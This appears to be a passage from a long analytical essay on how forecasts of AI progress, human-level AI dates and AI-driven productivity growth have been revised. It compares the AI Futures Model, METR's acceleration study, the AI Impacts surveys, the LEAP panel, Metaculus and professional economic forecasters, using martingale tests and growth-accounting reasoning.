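The pilot's threefold event, six years of progress in two, has not happened, and the November study is far from settling whether it will. Two years at 1.9 times the old pace would produce only 3.8 years of progress, and the two studies use different baselines. The two-year period must also begin by January 2027 to end before 2029, so the pace would have to triple almost at once, or rise well above threefold later to make up for a slow start.

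The pilot also asked what evidence would change people's minds. The superforecasters' median forecast rose from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%, if AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. High scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. But most of the disagreement about acceleration was over whether AI could do long, loosely defined research, which METR's index of well-specified tasks doesn't measure.

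### Money as a rival explanation

Critics explain faster progress more simply, as the result of companies spending more. The two economists Naam cites hold this view, and Mother Jones similarly argues that recent progress in general came with large amounts of new money and computing power, which may not continue.

High spending alone doesn't explain an acceleration. If computing power triples every year and progress depends on its logarithm, progress is steady. For progress to speed up, spending has to grow by a larger multiple than before. Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in early 2026, but attributes most of the rise to Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10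 times. Anthropic's own growth was roughly steady, so revenue gives little reason for Anthropic in particular to speed up.

Spending could still have contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also pay for experiments, staff, data and running their AI agents. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on AI systems that do research, both the AI and the money have caused the result. The published evidence can't show whether the acceleration would continue if budgets stopped growing, which is the question that matters for policy.

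New training methods may also have contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the earlier 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, an explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing research. If a similar change arrived in late 2025, which METR's remark about other causes allows for, AI's share would be smaller than 80%. If its share were half, the speed-up caused by AI would be 1.45, still above Greenblatt's range.

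The strongest contrary evidence comes from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. OpenAI published its own figures after METR's report, and according to Mother Jones they show only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, though its employees find AI very useful. Either Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research, or one company's benchmark trend is a noisy measure of progress across the industry.

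### Does a refitted model still lead the data?

The AI Futures Model projects changes that nobody has yet observed, such as a rising pace of research, so in form it is a leading forecast. But its dates have followed results, as a lagging forecast's would. They moved later after a disappointing 2025, then earlier three times in a row in 2026, after METR's new measurements, more data on uplift, and the report on Anthropic.

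Three revisions in one direction are weak evidence by themselves. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would agree a quarter of the time. The 4% is stronger evidence, because the authors stated it less than three months before METR's report and it concerned the model's central quantity. But its strength depends on METR being right. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace is 1.3 and 80% of the increase is due to AI, the speed-up from AI is 1.24. Greenblatt expected that figure, and it would not have been much of a surprise.

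In December 2025 the authors cut the research speed-up they expected before full automation, which was the main reason their dates moved later. The METR study suggests that the cut was a mistake, or at least too large. The original scenario's 1.9-fold speed-up for the end of 2026 now looks closer to the truth than the forecast from the more careful model that replaced it. The scenario was still too fast on valuations and SWE-bench, and will almost certainly be too fast on time horizons. The cut wasn't careless, since the best evidence in December showed little or no gain in programmers' productivity. But refitting to the latest data moved the forecast away from a speed-up that the model's causal reasoning implied.

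The November update may repeat the problem in the other direction. The authors listed the date at which several methods expect a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rise in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
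| Anthropic's levels of research automation | late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | mid-2028 |

These methods agree fairly well, as the three anchors did in August, but most of them depend on Anthropic's internal figures, so an error there would shift them together. The February date has a further weakness because keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact. Runs with a speed-up of 1.3 also fit METR's findings reasonably well and were far more likely under the August model, so a forecaster who weighed both would choose a later date. The dates moved later when the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

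The authors accounted for much of this. They call their diagnosis of the model's failure preliminary, and they put the chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction in which forecasts changed, but he thinks people who changed theirs sharply in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress all year.

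A fairer test of the model would freeze each version and score its predictions for the following quarters, instead of comparing its latest dates with the latest news. The August version has already done badly on that test. The November methods disagree by more than a year, and the filtered model's median is February 2027, so its forecast will be tested first.

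## Expected dates for human-level AI

AI 2027 moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, and nobody can yet say whether the latest ones are right. The same is true of every forecast of when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Until that happens, analysts can't calculate how early or late a forecast was, so they can only study how forecasts are revised. The longest record of revisions by AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016.

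### Four surveys of researchers

AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year when the average reaches 50%. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey.

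| Survey | Respondents | Year HLMI reaches 50% | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date moved only two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so most of the eight-year drop in the expected wait came from the six years that had passed. The date moved much more in the 14 months between the second and third surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives this shift as 13 years, which implies a date of 2060 for the 2022 survey instead of the 2059 first published.

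AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026. By then, the views were 21 months old and predated most of the progress in reasoning models.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It dropped some of the responses because it had invited the wrong people. A reader of Grace's (2024) summary of the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI might not have opened the invitation and would have answered differently. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the comparison, like LEAP's weighting, covers only the traits that the organisers recorded, not opinions.

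The survey's organisers also think it under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts collects addresses. These employees tend to expect fast progress, so the survey's dates are probably too late. If their share of the sample has been shrinking, opinion across the field has moved further toward earlier dates than the table shows.

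### How much the question matters

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers put this date at 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and this date should nearly coincide with the HLMI date. In the latest survey it is 56 years later, a gap nearly three times the total revision in the HLMI date since 2016. Sarma and colleagues treat the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey as a clear case of framing effects.

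The survey's organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large. One plausible reason is that the questions about occupations first make people think of particular jobs, including those that will be hardest to automate. "Every task" is abstract, so people may more readily accept that AI could do it all. On this view, the researchers have only a loose sense that AI is progressing quickly, and the year they give depends on the wording of the question, so neither date is their real opinion.

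Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. This change is more believable than either date because it appears under two very different wordings. Comparisons over time are the best use of these surveys if the questions stay the same. AI Impacts has kept them nearly identical, but a 2019 survey by another team reworded the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not comparable.

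The choice of respondents has been less stable. The 2016 and 2022 surveys sampled authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones sampled from six venues. If authors from the four new venues had made up half the 2023 sample and had always expected HLMI 20 years sooner than the rest, the combined date would have fallen by about ten years without anyone changing their mind. Nothing suggests that the difference was this large, and ChatGPT more naturally explains most of the fall, but the 12-year figure is partly a comparison between different groups of people.

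Older surveys cast some doubt on the idea that expected dates have steadily moved earlier. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The midpoint of that range, 2045, is 16 years earlier than the AI Impacts date from 2016 and only three years later than the one from December 2024. However, the definition was easier to meet, since it required machines to do most professions about as well as a typical person, and the sample was small and mixed. The apparent move to later dates between 2013 and 2016 therefore probably reflects differences in the question and the panel.

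A poll from October 2026 used a looser definition and got much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought such a system already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but a system that a fifth of the panel thinks already exists can't be the same thing as HLMI.

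### The panel's date

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, forecast in its eighth wave, in spring 2026, whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, in which year. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

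The median expert gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would be developed. Assuming that it is, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is a conditional forecast that leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century or that the panel never agrees it has. For AGI to have an even chance overall, the conditional probability must be 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts the median expert's year for that at about 2057. This is approximate, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

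On the same basis, the panel gave AGI roughly a 25% chance by 2042, when the AI Impacts respondents gave HLMI 50%. The panel's definition is in most respects easier to meet because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. Its date should therefore be earlier, but it is 15 years later. Requiring a majority of panellists to agree may explain some of the difference, since opinion could trail the technology by years. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, who may expect slower change than machine-learning researchers do. The institute has asked this question only once, so there is no revision to examine yet.

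### A milestone that may have come 28 years early

In the December 2024 survey, respondents' median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem comparable to one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Unlike HLMI, this milestone may already have been reached.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a mathematician who called the conjecture arguably the best-known problem in its branch of geometry. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers used the same technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample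 to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and OpenAI then claimed to have solved ten more open problems. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reports that the company claimed in September to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

A second claim followed within weeks. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, on 20 November. djbinder treats the result as settled, but a proof this new needs checking by independent mathematicians. It is also arguable whether a proof by a mathematician working with AI counts as AI solving the problem.

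A researcher who in December 2024 thought the milestone equally likely in each remaining year, with even odds by 2054, would have given it only about a 4% chance by September 2026. A researcher who expected AI to improve would have put more of the probability in later years and given it an even lower chance by that date. If OpenAI's proof holds, these forecasts were far off. If a problem's age is enough to qualify it, the unit distance result arguably met the milestone four months earlier.

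LEAP's experts disagreed widely on a similar question. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Spread evenly over the years, those chances are about 10% and 2% a year. If the proof holds, the more confident experts' forecasts will look much better than the others', but hardly any of those experts can have expected a proof within about a year.

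The researchers also expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042, but not to solve a great mathematical problem until 12 years later. These answers are consistent, because people had not solved those problems either, but they suggest that respondents judged each question separately, without a common picture of how AI would develop. Reaching one milestone early is therefore only a weak reason to bring their HLMI date forward by a similar amount. It is still some reason to bring the date forward, because mathematics was supposed to be among the hard parts.

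### The dates on Metaculus

Surveys are taken every year or so, while Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time. The site has two long-running questions on general AI. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a modest Turing test by being mistaken for a person in conversation, answer tricky questions about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from fewer than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" must pass a much harder two-hour Turing test, do well on MMLU and a set of programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

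In 2020 the Metaculus crowd expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By December 2024 its median forecast was 2031. On 26 July 2026 the median was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median for weakly general AI that day was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. This was later than the August 2025 median, although benchmark scores had risen quickly in between.

The forecast date can move later even as AI improves, because the questions require one system to meet every condition. The date depends on whichever condition takes longest, so better scores on the others don't change it. Language models have long been good enough at the exam questions, so the crowd is forecasting when a developer will choose to train a general model to play an old video game, when somebody will run a formal Turing test and, for the stronger question, when robots will become dexterous.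 Progress on FrontierMath has little bearing on any of these. Forecasters who read the conditions closely after a year of impressive models would have had good reason to choose a later date, though anyone who saw only the chart might have concluded that they were losing faith in AI.

### Why a date drifts when nothing happens

An expected date can also move later simply because the event hasn't happened. If an event has a 5% chance of occurring each year, regardless of what came before, the average wait is 20 years. After a year without the event, the average wait is still 20 years, so the expected date is now a year later. If the event occurs in the first year, the original date was 19 years too late. The two possibilities balance, since 95% × 1 year = 5% × 19 years, so the forecast passes the martingale test. But until the event happens, observers see only the years that move the date later.

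Forecasters who think the chance of general AI arriving rises as AI improves should push back their expected date by less than a year per year if they learn nothing new. Someone sure that it will arrive in 2032 has no reason to change that date before then. A forecast that moves later by anywhere from zero to about a year per year is therefore consistent with having learned nothing new. Metaculus's date for the first general AI system became later by roughly one to two years in the 19 months after December 2024, and the expected wait stayed at six to seven years. On this evidence, forecasters there behaved as if the period had brought no net news about general AI as the question defines it.

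By the same reasoning, the researchers' revisions are larger than they look. With no news and a constant yearly chance of HLMI, their expected date would have moved from 2061 to 2069 by 2024. Instead it was 2042, or 27 years earlier.

### Applying the martingale test

The expected date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier three times, by 2, 12 and 5 years. Forecasters who react too slowly, adjusting only partly to each piece of news, would produce revisions in one direction like these. The last two revisions each cover 14 months, and their sizes would fit a group adjusting to ChatGPT in stages, with each revision about 40% as large as the one before. If so, the next survey should find a date about two years earlier still, even without further news. But the sizes fit equally well with two separate pieces of news about AI progress, the second less significant than the first.

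Dates also exaggerate how much opinion changed. The martingale test applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as HLMI existing by 2047. The table therefore converts each survey's date into that probability, again assuming an equal chance every year. The assumption is crude, but for the 2023 survey it gives 11% by 2027, close to the respondents' own answer of 10%.

| Survey | Implied chance of HLMI by 2047 |
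|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% |
| 2022 | 37% |
| 2023 | 50% |
| 2024 | 59% |

The 19-year revision corresponds to a rise in probability from 37% to 59%. A rational forecaster's probability can have up to a 63% chance (37/59) of rising that far or further, so this history is not suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin's measure supports the same conclusion. Total movement is 0.024 and uncertainty rose by 0.007, so excess movement is about 0.03. Even movement of 2 on a single question would not be enough to show that a forecaster is irrational.

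In 2020, the Metaculus crowd forecast a wait of 50 years for general AI. If the chance is equal every year, that implies about a 14% chance by 2031. By December 2024, the crowd gave 50%. At most 28% of rational forecasters who start at 14% would ever reach 50%, so this is mild evidence that the crowd began too low. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of an equal chance every year. Someone who thought in 2020 that general AI was very unlikely within ten years would have started below 14% and moved further.

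The test also assumes a single forecaster, but these forecasts come from groups whose membership changes. AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so its results, unlike LEAP's, can't show whether individuals changed their minds.

### Metaculus's record on questions that have resolved

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't be scored yet, so the next best evidence is how the same Metaculus crowd did on AI questions that have been resolved. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023, when Open Philanthropy last updated its analysis. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions on the site with numerical answers. Higher is better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat that even spread, so they were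 informative, but much less so than the crowd's forecasts usually are, despite prize money.

The pooled forecasts were not biased toward fast or slow progress overall, because underestimates on benchmarks roughly cancelled out overestimates on other measures. The crowd could also be badly overconfident. When it overestimated, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, whereas a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many outcomes in the second range as in the first.

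Metaculus has also scored its crowd's forecasts on a larger set of 152 resolved AI questions, 64 of them with yes-or-no answers, and found that they were better than chance but worse than the crowd's average on other subjects. Forecasts on an earlier set of questions, run in 2019 and 2020, scored better, with an average log score of 1.77 on numerical questions, but only 11 of those had resolved.

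All of this evidence is more than three years old. Most of the questions that Open Philanthropy studied resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after. Forecasts were no less accurate on questions with about two years to run than on those with less than one, which is mildly encouraging for longer forecasts. But the crowd now expects the first general AI system in about six years, and none of the resolved questions tested its accuracy over a period close to that long.

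## Forecasts of productivity and growth

Many long-run forecasts of economic growth have already resolved, unlike forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The longest consistent series on productivity comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. According to the Philadelphia Fed's page on the survey, two other organisations began it in 1968 and the bank took it over in 1990. Each first quarter, the bank asks its panel how fast labour productivity, or output per hour of work, will grow on average over the next ten years. Kishor compared the median answers with the growth that followed.

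| Survey | Ten-year forecast | Growth over the next ten years | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5% | 2.1% to 2.7% | +0.6 to +1.2 |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.3% | known in 2033 | |
| 2025 | 1.6% | known in 2035 | |
| 2026 | 1.8% | known in 2036 | |

The panel kept its forecast at 1.5% as the internet boom began, didn't raise it until 2000, and reached 2.5% just as the boom ended. The forecasters expected the next decade to look like the recent past. They were not simply pessimists, since their forecasts were first too low and then too high. In February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, they lowered their forecast to 1.3%, and they began raising it a year later.

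According to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel raised its productivity forecast by 0.2 points in a year but left its ten-year forecast for growth in gross domestic product (GDP) at 2.1%. GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked, so the panel must have expected slower growth in hours to offset the higher productivity.

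The bank won't ask about productivity again until early 2027, but its later surveys contain some clues. The forecast for GDP growth in 2026 rose from 1.8% in late 2025 to 2.5% in the first survey of 2026, then fell to 2.2% in the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) and 2.1% in its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). The third-quarter panel expected employers to add about 40,700 jobs a month in 2026, or about 0.3% of US payroll jobs over a year. With GDP growth of 2.1%, output per job would grow by about 1.8%, the same as the ten-year productivity forecast. However, the forecast for growth in 2029 rose from 1.9% to 2.4% in six months. This may be an early sign of more optimism about the long run, or it may come from changes in a panel of only 32 to 37 people.

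### Figures that changed after publication

Forecasters in the 1990s relied on productivity figures that turned out to be wrong. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) traces what economists could have known at each date. In early 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 0.8% in 1996. A year later it raised the figure to 1.9%, because a new survey of working hours had lowered its estimate of hours growth by 0.6 points and its estimate of output had risen. By 2007 the figure was 2.7%, partly because government statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999, which added to measured output.

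Revisions of this size were typical. The first ten estimates of 1996 growth had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, larger than the rise in the ten-year forecast since 2023. Average growth over the previous ten years was 0.7% in the figures published in February 1997, and Kishor points out that the panel's 1.5% forecast was optimistic by comparison.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic and budget projections for Congress, had the same problem. In January 1997 it projected that productivity would grow by 1.15% a year for ten years, and four years later it projected 2.7%. Over the same period, the published average growth rate for the previous ten years rose from 0.7% to 2.2%. Both projections were about half a percentage point above that average, so CBO raised its projection by about as much as the average had risen.

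The revision had large effects on budget forecasts. In 1997 CBO projected a federal deficit of $278 billion for 2007, and in 2001 it projected a surplus of $573 billion for the same year. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute much of the change to faster productivity growth. The government ran a deficit in 2007, partly because of tax cuts, wars and slower growth.

Jorgenson and colleagues knew this history but made the opposite mistake. They projected growth of 2.5% a year for the decade after 2006 and saw little evidence that productivity growth would return to the low rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Kishor's figure for the decade after 2004, which mostly overlaps with theirs, is 1.3%. They also noticed that recent revisions had mostly been downward, so a forecaster today can't assume that current productivity figures are too low.

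### How quickly a forecaster should react

Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that the largest source of changes in estimates of the US productivity trend is growth in later years. Data revisions, which often come several years after the first release, and publication delays also add uncertainty. Even with perfect data, an economist needs to see more years of growth before she can tell a new trend from one good year.

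A forecaster can calculate how much weight one year deserves. Suppose measured growth varies around its trend by a standard deviation of 1.5 points a year, which is plausible for the United States, and the trend itself shifts by a standard deviation of 0.2 points a year. The best estimate of the trend then comes from partial adjustment with

λ = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

where q is the variance of the trend's shifts divided by the variance of the noise. Here q is 0.018 and λ is about one eighth. If the trend suddenly rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, the forecaster's estimate will on average be 1.7% after two years, 2.0% after five and 2.2% after ten. Her forecasts lag, but reacting faster would make them worse in the long run, because she would mistake more good years for new trends.

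With the same λ, the error in the 1996 figure, 0.8% instead of 2.7%, would have made a forecaster's estimate roughly 0.24 points too low (1.9/8 ≈ 0.24). That is between a fifth and two fifths of the panel's error in the 1990s. Errors in other years would add to this, but noise and slow learning would explain much of the delay even if the 1996 figure had been right.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that a simple updating rule of this type, applied to the figures available at the time, matched economists' long-run productivity forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s. Jorgenson and colleagues report that the rule's estimate of the trend rose from 1.0% in 1997 to 2.2% in 2001, much as the official projections did. Kuang's *Long Run Growth Uncertainty* also finds that macroeconomic forecasters learn gradually, which leaves persistent gaps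 between long-run growth forecasts and estimates of trend growth.

### Testing errors against revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions is a poor fit for this series. It requires two forecasts of the same quantity, but the panel forecasts a new ten-year period each year. Also, only three non-overlapping ten-year periods have ended since 1992, so any slope would depend on a handful of events.

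The closest published evidence concerns CBO's forecasts of GDP growth from 1976 to 2019. The learning model of Farmer and colleagues also reproduces the predictable errors in these forecasts. According to their slides, growth was on average 0.27 percentage points higher than CBO forecast one year ahead, 0.27 points lower than it forecast two years ahead, and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower than it forecast three to five years ahead. None of these averages is clearly different from zero, because their standard errors are nearly as large or larger.

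The productivity panel raised its forecast by a full point between 1998 and 2004, and growth then came in 1.2 points below it. If the panel had just been adjusting too little, growth would have come in above the raised forecast. Its record looks more like the result of extending the recent average, which gives forecasts that are too low after a slow decade and too high after a fast one.

CBO (2023) reviews its own forecasting record and finds that its forecasts have been roughly as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. It lists changes in productivity trends and data revisions among the main sources of error for all forecasters.

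### Starting from causes

Forecasters can start from the technology to predict growth before it appears in the data. In growth accounting, the standard method, a type of equipment adds to growth roughly its share of national income times the rate at which its quantity grows. If computers account for 1% of income and their quantity grows by 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth. At 4% of income, they would add 0.8 points. Computers seemed to be everywhere in the 1980s but did not show up in the growth figures because they were a very small share of all equipment and buildings. Economists who expected that share to rise could have forecast the boom of the late 1990s, but they would have had to predict a surge in investment, and few did.

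Economists have made similar calculations for AI, with widely varying results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and equipment can't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do profitably. Aghion and Bunel rely on a study of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with suitable software. Their causal model of the economy could therefore be right and still produce a forecast that lags behind AI progress, because its input is out of date.

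Kishor looked for signs that the professional panel reasons from causes. In standard theory, faster productivity growth raises the return on investment and therefore inflation-adjusted interest rates, so a forecaster who expects one should expect the other. Before 2010, the panel's forecasts of the two had a correlation of −0.54, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Since 2011 it has been +0.61. This is some evidence that forecasters now connect the two, but it comes from only about 15 yearly surveys.

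### Growth under three kinds of AI progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast economic outcomes first without assuming anything about AI, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. AI counted as capable of a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people.

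The table gives the economists' answers. The probabilities are averages, and the growth rates are median forecasts for the five years to 2030.

| Scenario | Freelance programming jobs AI can do | Probability | GDP growth | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | half of those that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | almost all of those that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
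| Rapid | better than all freelancers | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| No scenario assumed | | | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% GDP growth is higher than eight of the nine outside forecasts in the study, and those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%. It is also close to the 2.4% average for 2021 to 2025, so the economists nearly matched the no-change rule even though they thought substantial AI progress more likely than not. They explained that new technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would hold growth back. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants may also have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

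The economists' GDP forecasts are consistent with one another: weighting the forecasts for the three scenarios by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the forecast with no scenario. The same calculation for productivity gives 2.4%, but the economists forecast 2.0%. That is also their forecast for slow progress, and it is nearly the same as the current rate. Medians and averages need not add up exactly, but a 0.4-point gap suggests that many economists gave their overall productivity forecast without fully using their own views about AI.

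The groups' forecasts assuming rapid progress differ more for 2050 than for 2030. In most of its results, the study treats the AI company employees and policy researchers as a single group of AI experts.

| Group | No scenario, to 2030 | Rapid, to 2030 | Rapid, 2045 to 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
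| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

No group expects growth close to the 30% a year that some researchers consider possible if AI can replace most human labour. But under the economists' forecast for rapid progress, an extra point of annual growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than under their forecast that assumes no particular scenario. They also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from 62% now, and AI would cause about half of that fall.

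The sample limits these results. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 were in the final sample. Two of the 69 economists came from the group of prominent economists the researchers had tried to recruit.

### Disagreement about the pace and about the effects

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how AI will develop, or about what effects the same AI would have. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' combined forecast for 2030 to find out which matters more. The last column converts each share into percentage points of growth.

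| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.3 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.6 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.1 |

They conclude that economists disagree mostly about AI's effects. This contradicts a 2025 essay by the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued that the disagreement is about AI progress, not economics.

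Economists disagree about AI progress, even though the share is only 0.3%. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The share is small because the typical economist expects rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If two economists with that expectation give rapid progress a 7% and a 20% chance, their growth forecasts differ by just 0.13 points. If they expected it to add ten points, their forecasts would differ by 1.3. Cunningham could therefore be right about the public dispute between economists and AI company leaders, because this sample barely covers the most extreme views in that dispute.

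The calculation also merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because participants gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their forecasts that assumed no particular scenario. Disagreement about whether slow or moderate progress is more likely therefore counts as disagreement about effects. This probably changes little, since the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 percentage points apart. Participants may also have understood "rapid" differently, which would likewise be counted as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this was rare, judging from the written explanations.

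For the same reason, news about AI capabilities hardly changes these growth forecasts. If economists doubled their probability of rapid progress from 14% to 28%, their expected growth would rise by only about 0.14 points. In February 2026 the institute's expert panel, LEAP, gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

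### Whether to wait for the data

So far, the evidence favours the forecasters who expected AI to have little economic effect. In November 2025, economists surveyed by the National Association for Business Economics forecast US growth of 2% for 2026. Reuters' *Economists Expect Modest US Growth, Sticky Inflation in 2026* (2025) reports that they thought stronger productivity was the most likely reason growth might exceed that. By the third quarter of 2026, the Philadelphia Fed's panel expected 2.1%. It had also lowered its unemployment forecast for the coming year from 4.5% to between 4.2% and 4.3%, whereas mass job losses would have raised it. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than most forecasters expected, but it is still well under 1% of US GDP.

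The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers, and in August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

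People who expected the computer boom early also had a mixed record. In 1996, when published figures showed no sign of a rise in productivity, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan suggested that new technology might bring one before the century ended, and he was right. But those who in 2004 still expected rapid growth were wrong.

The argument against waiting for the official figures is that they can't yet show whether AI has had a modest effect. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points around its trend, a rise in the trend takes about (2 × 1.5/rise)² years to reach twice the standard error, assuming that the old trend is known and each year's noise is independent.

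| Rise in productivity growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 |
| 1.2 points (the economists' forecast for rapid progress) | 6 |
| 3 points | 1 |

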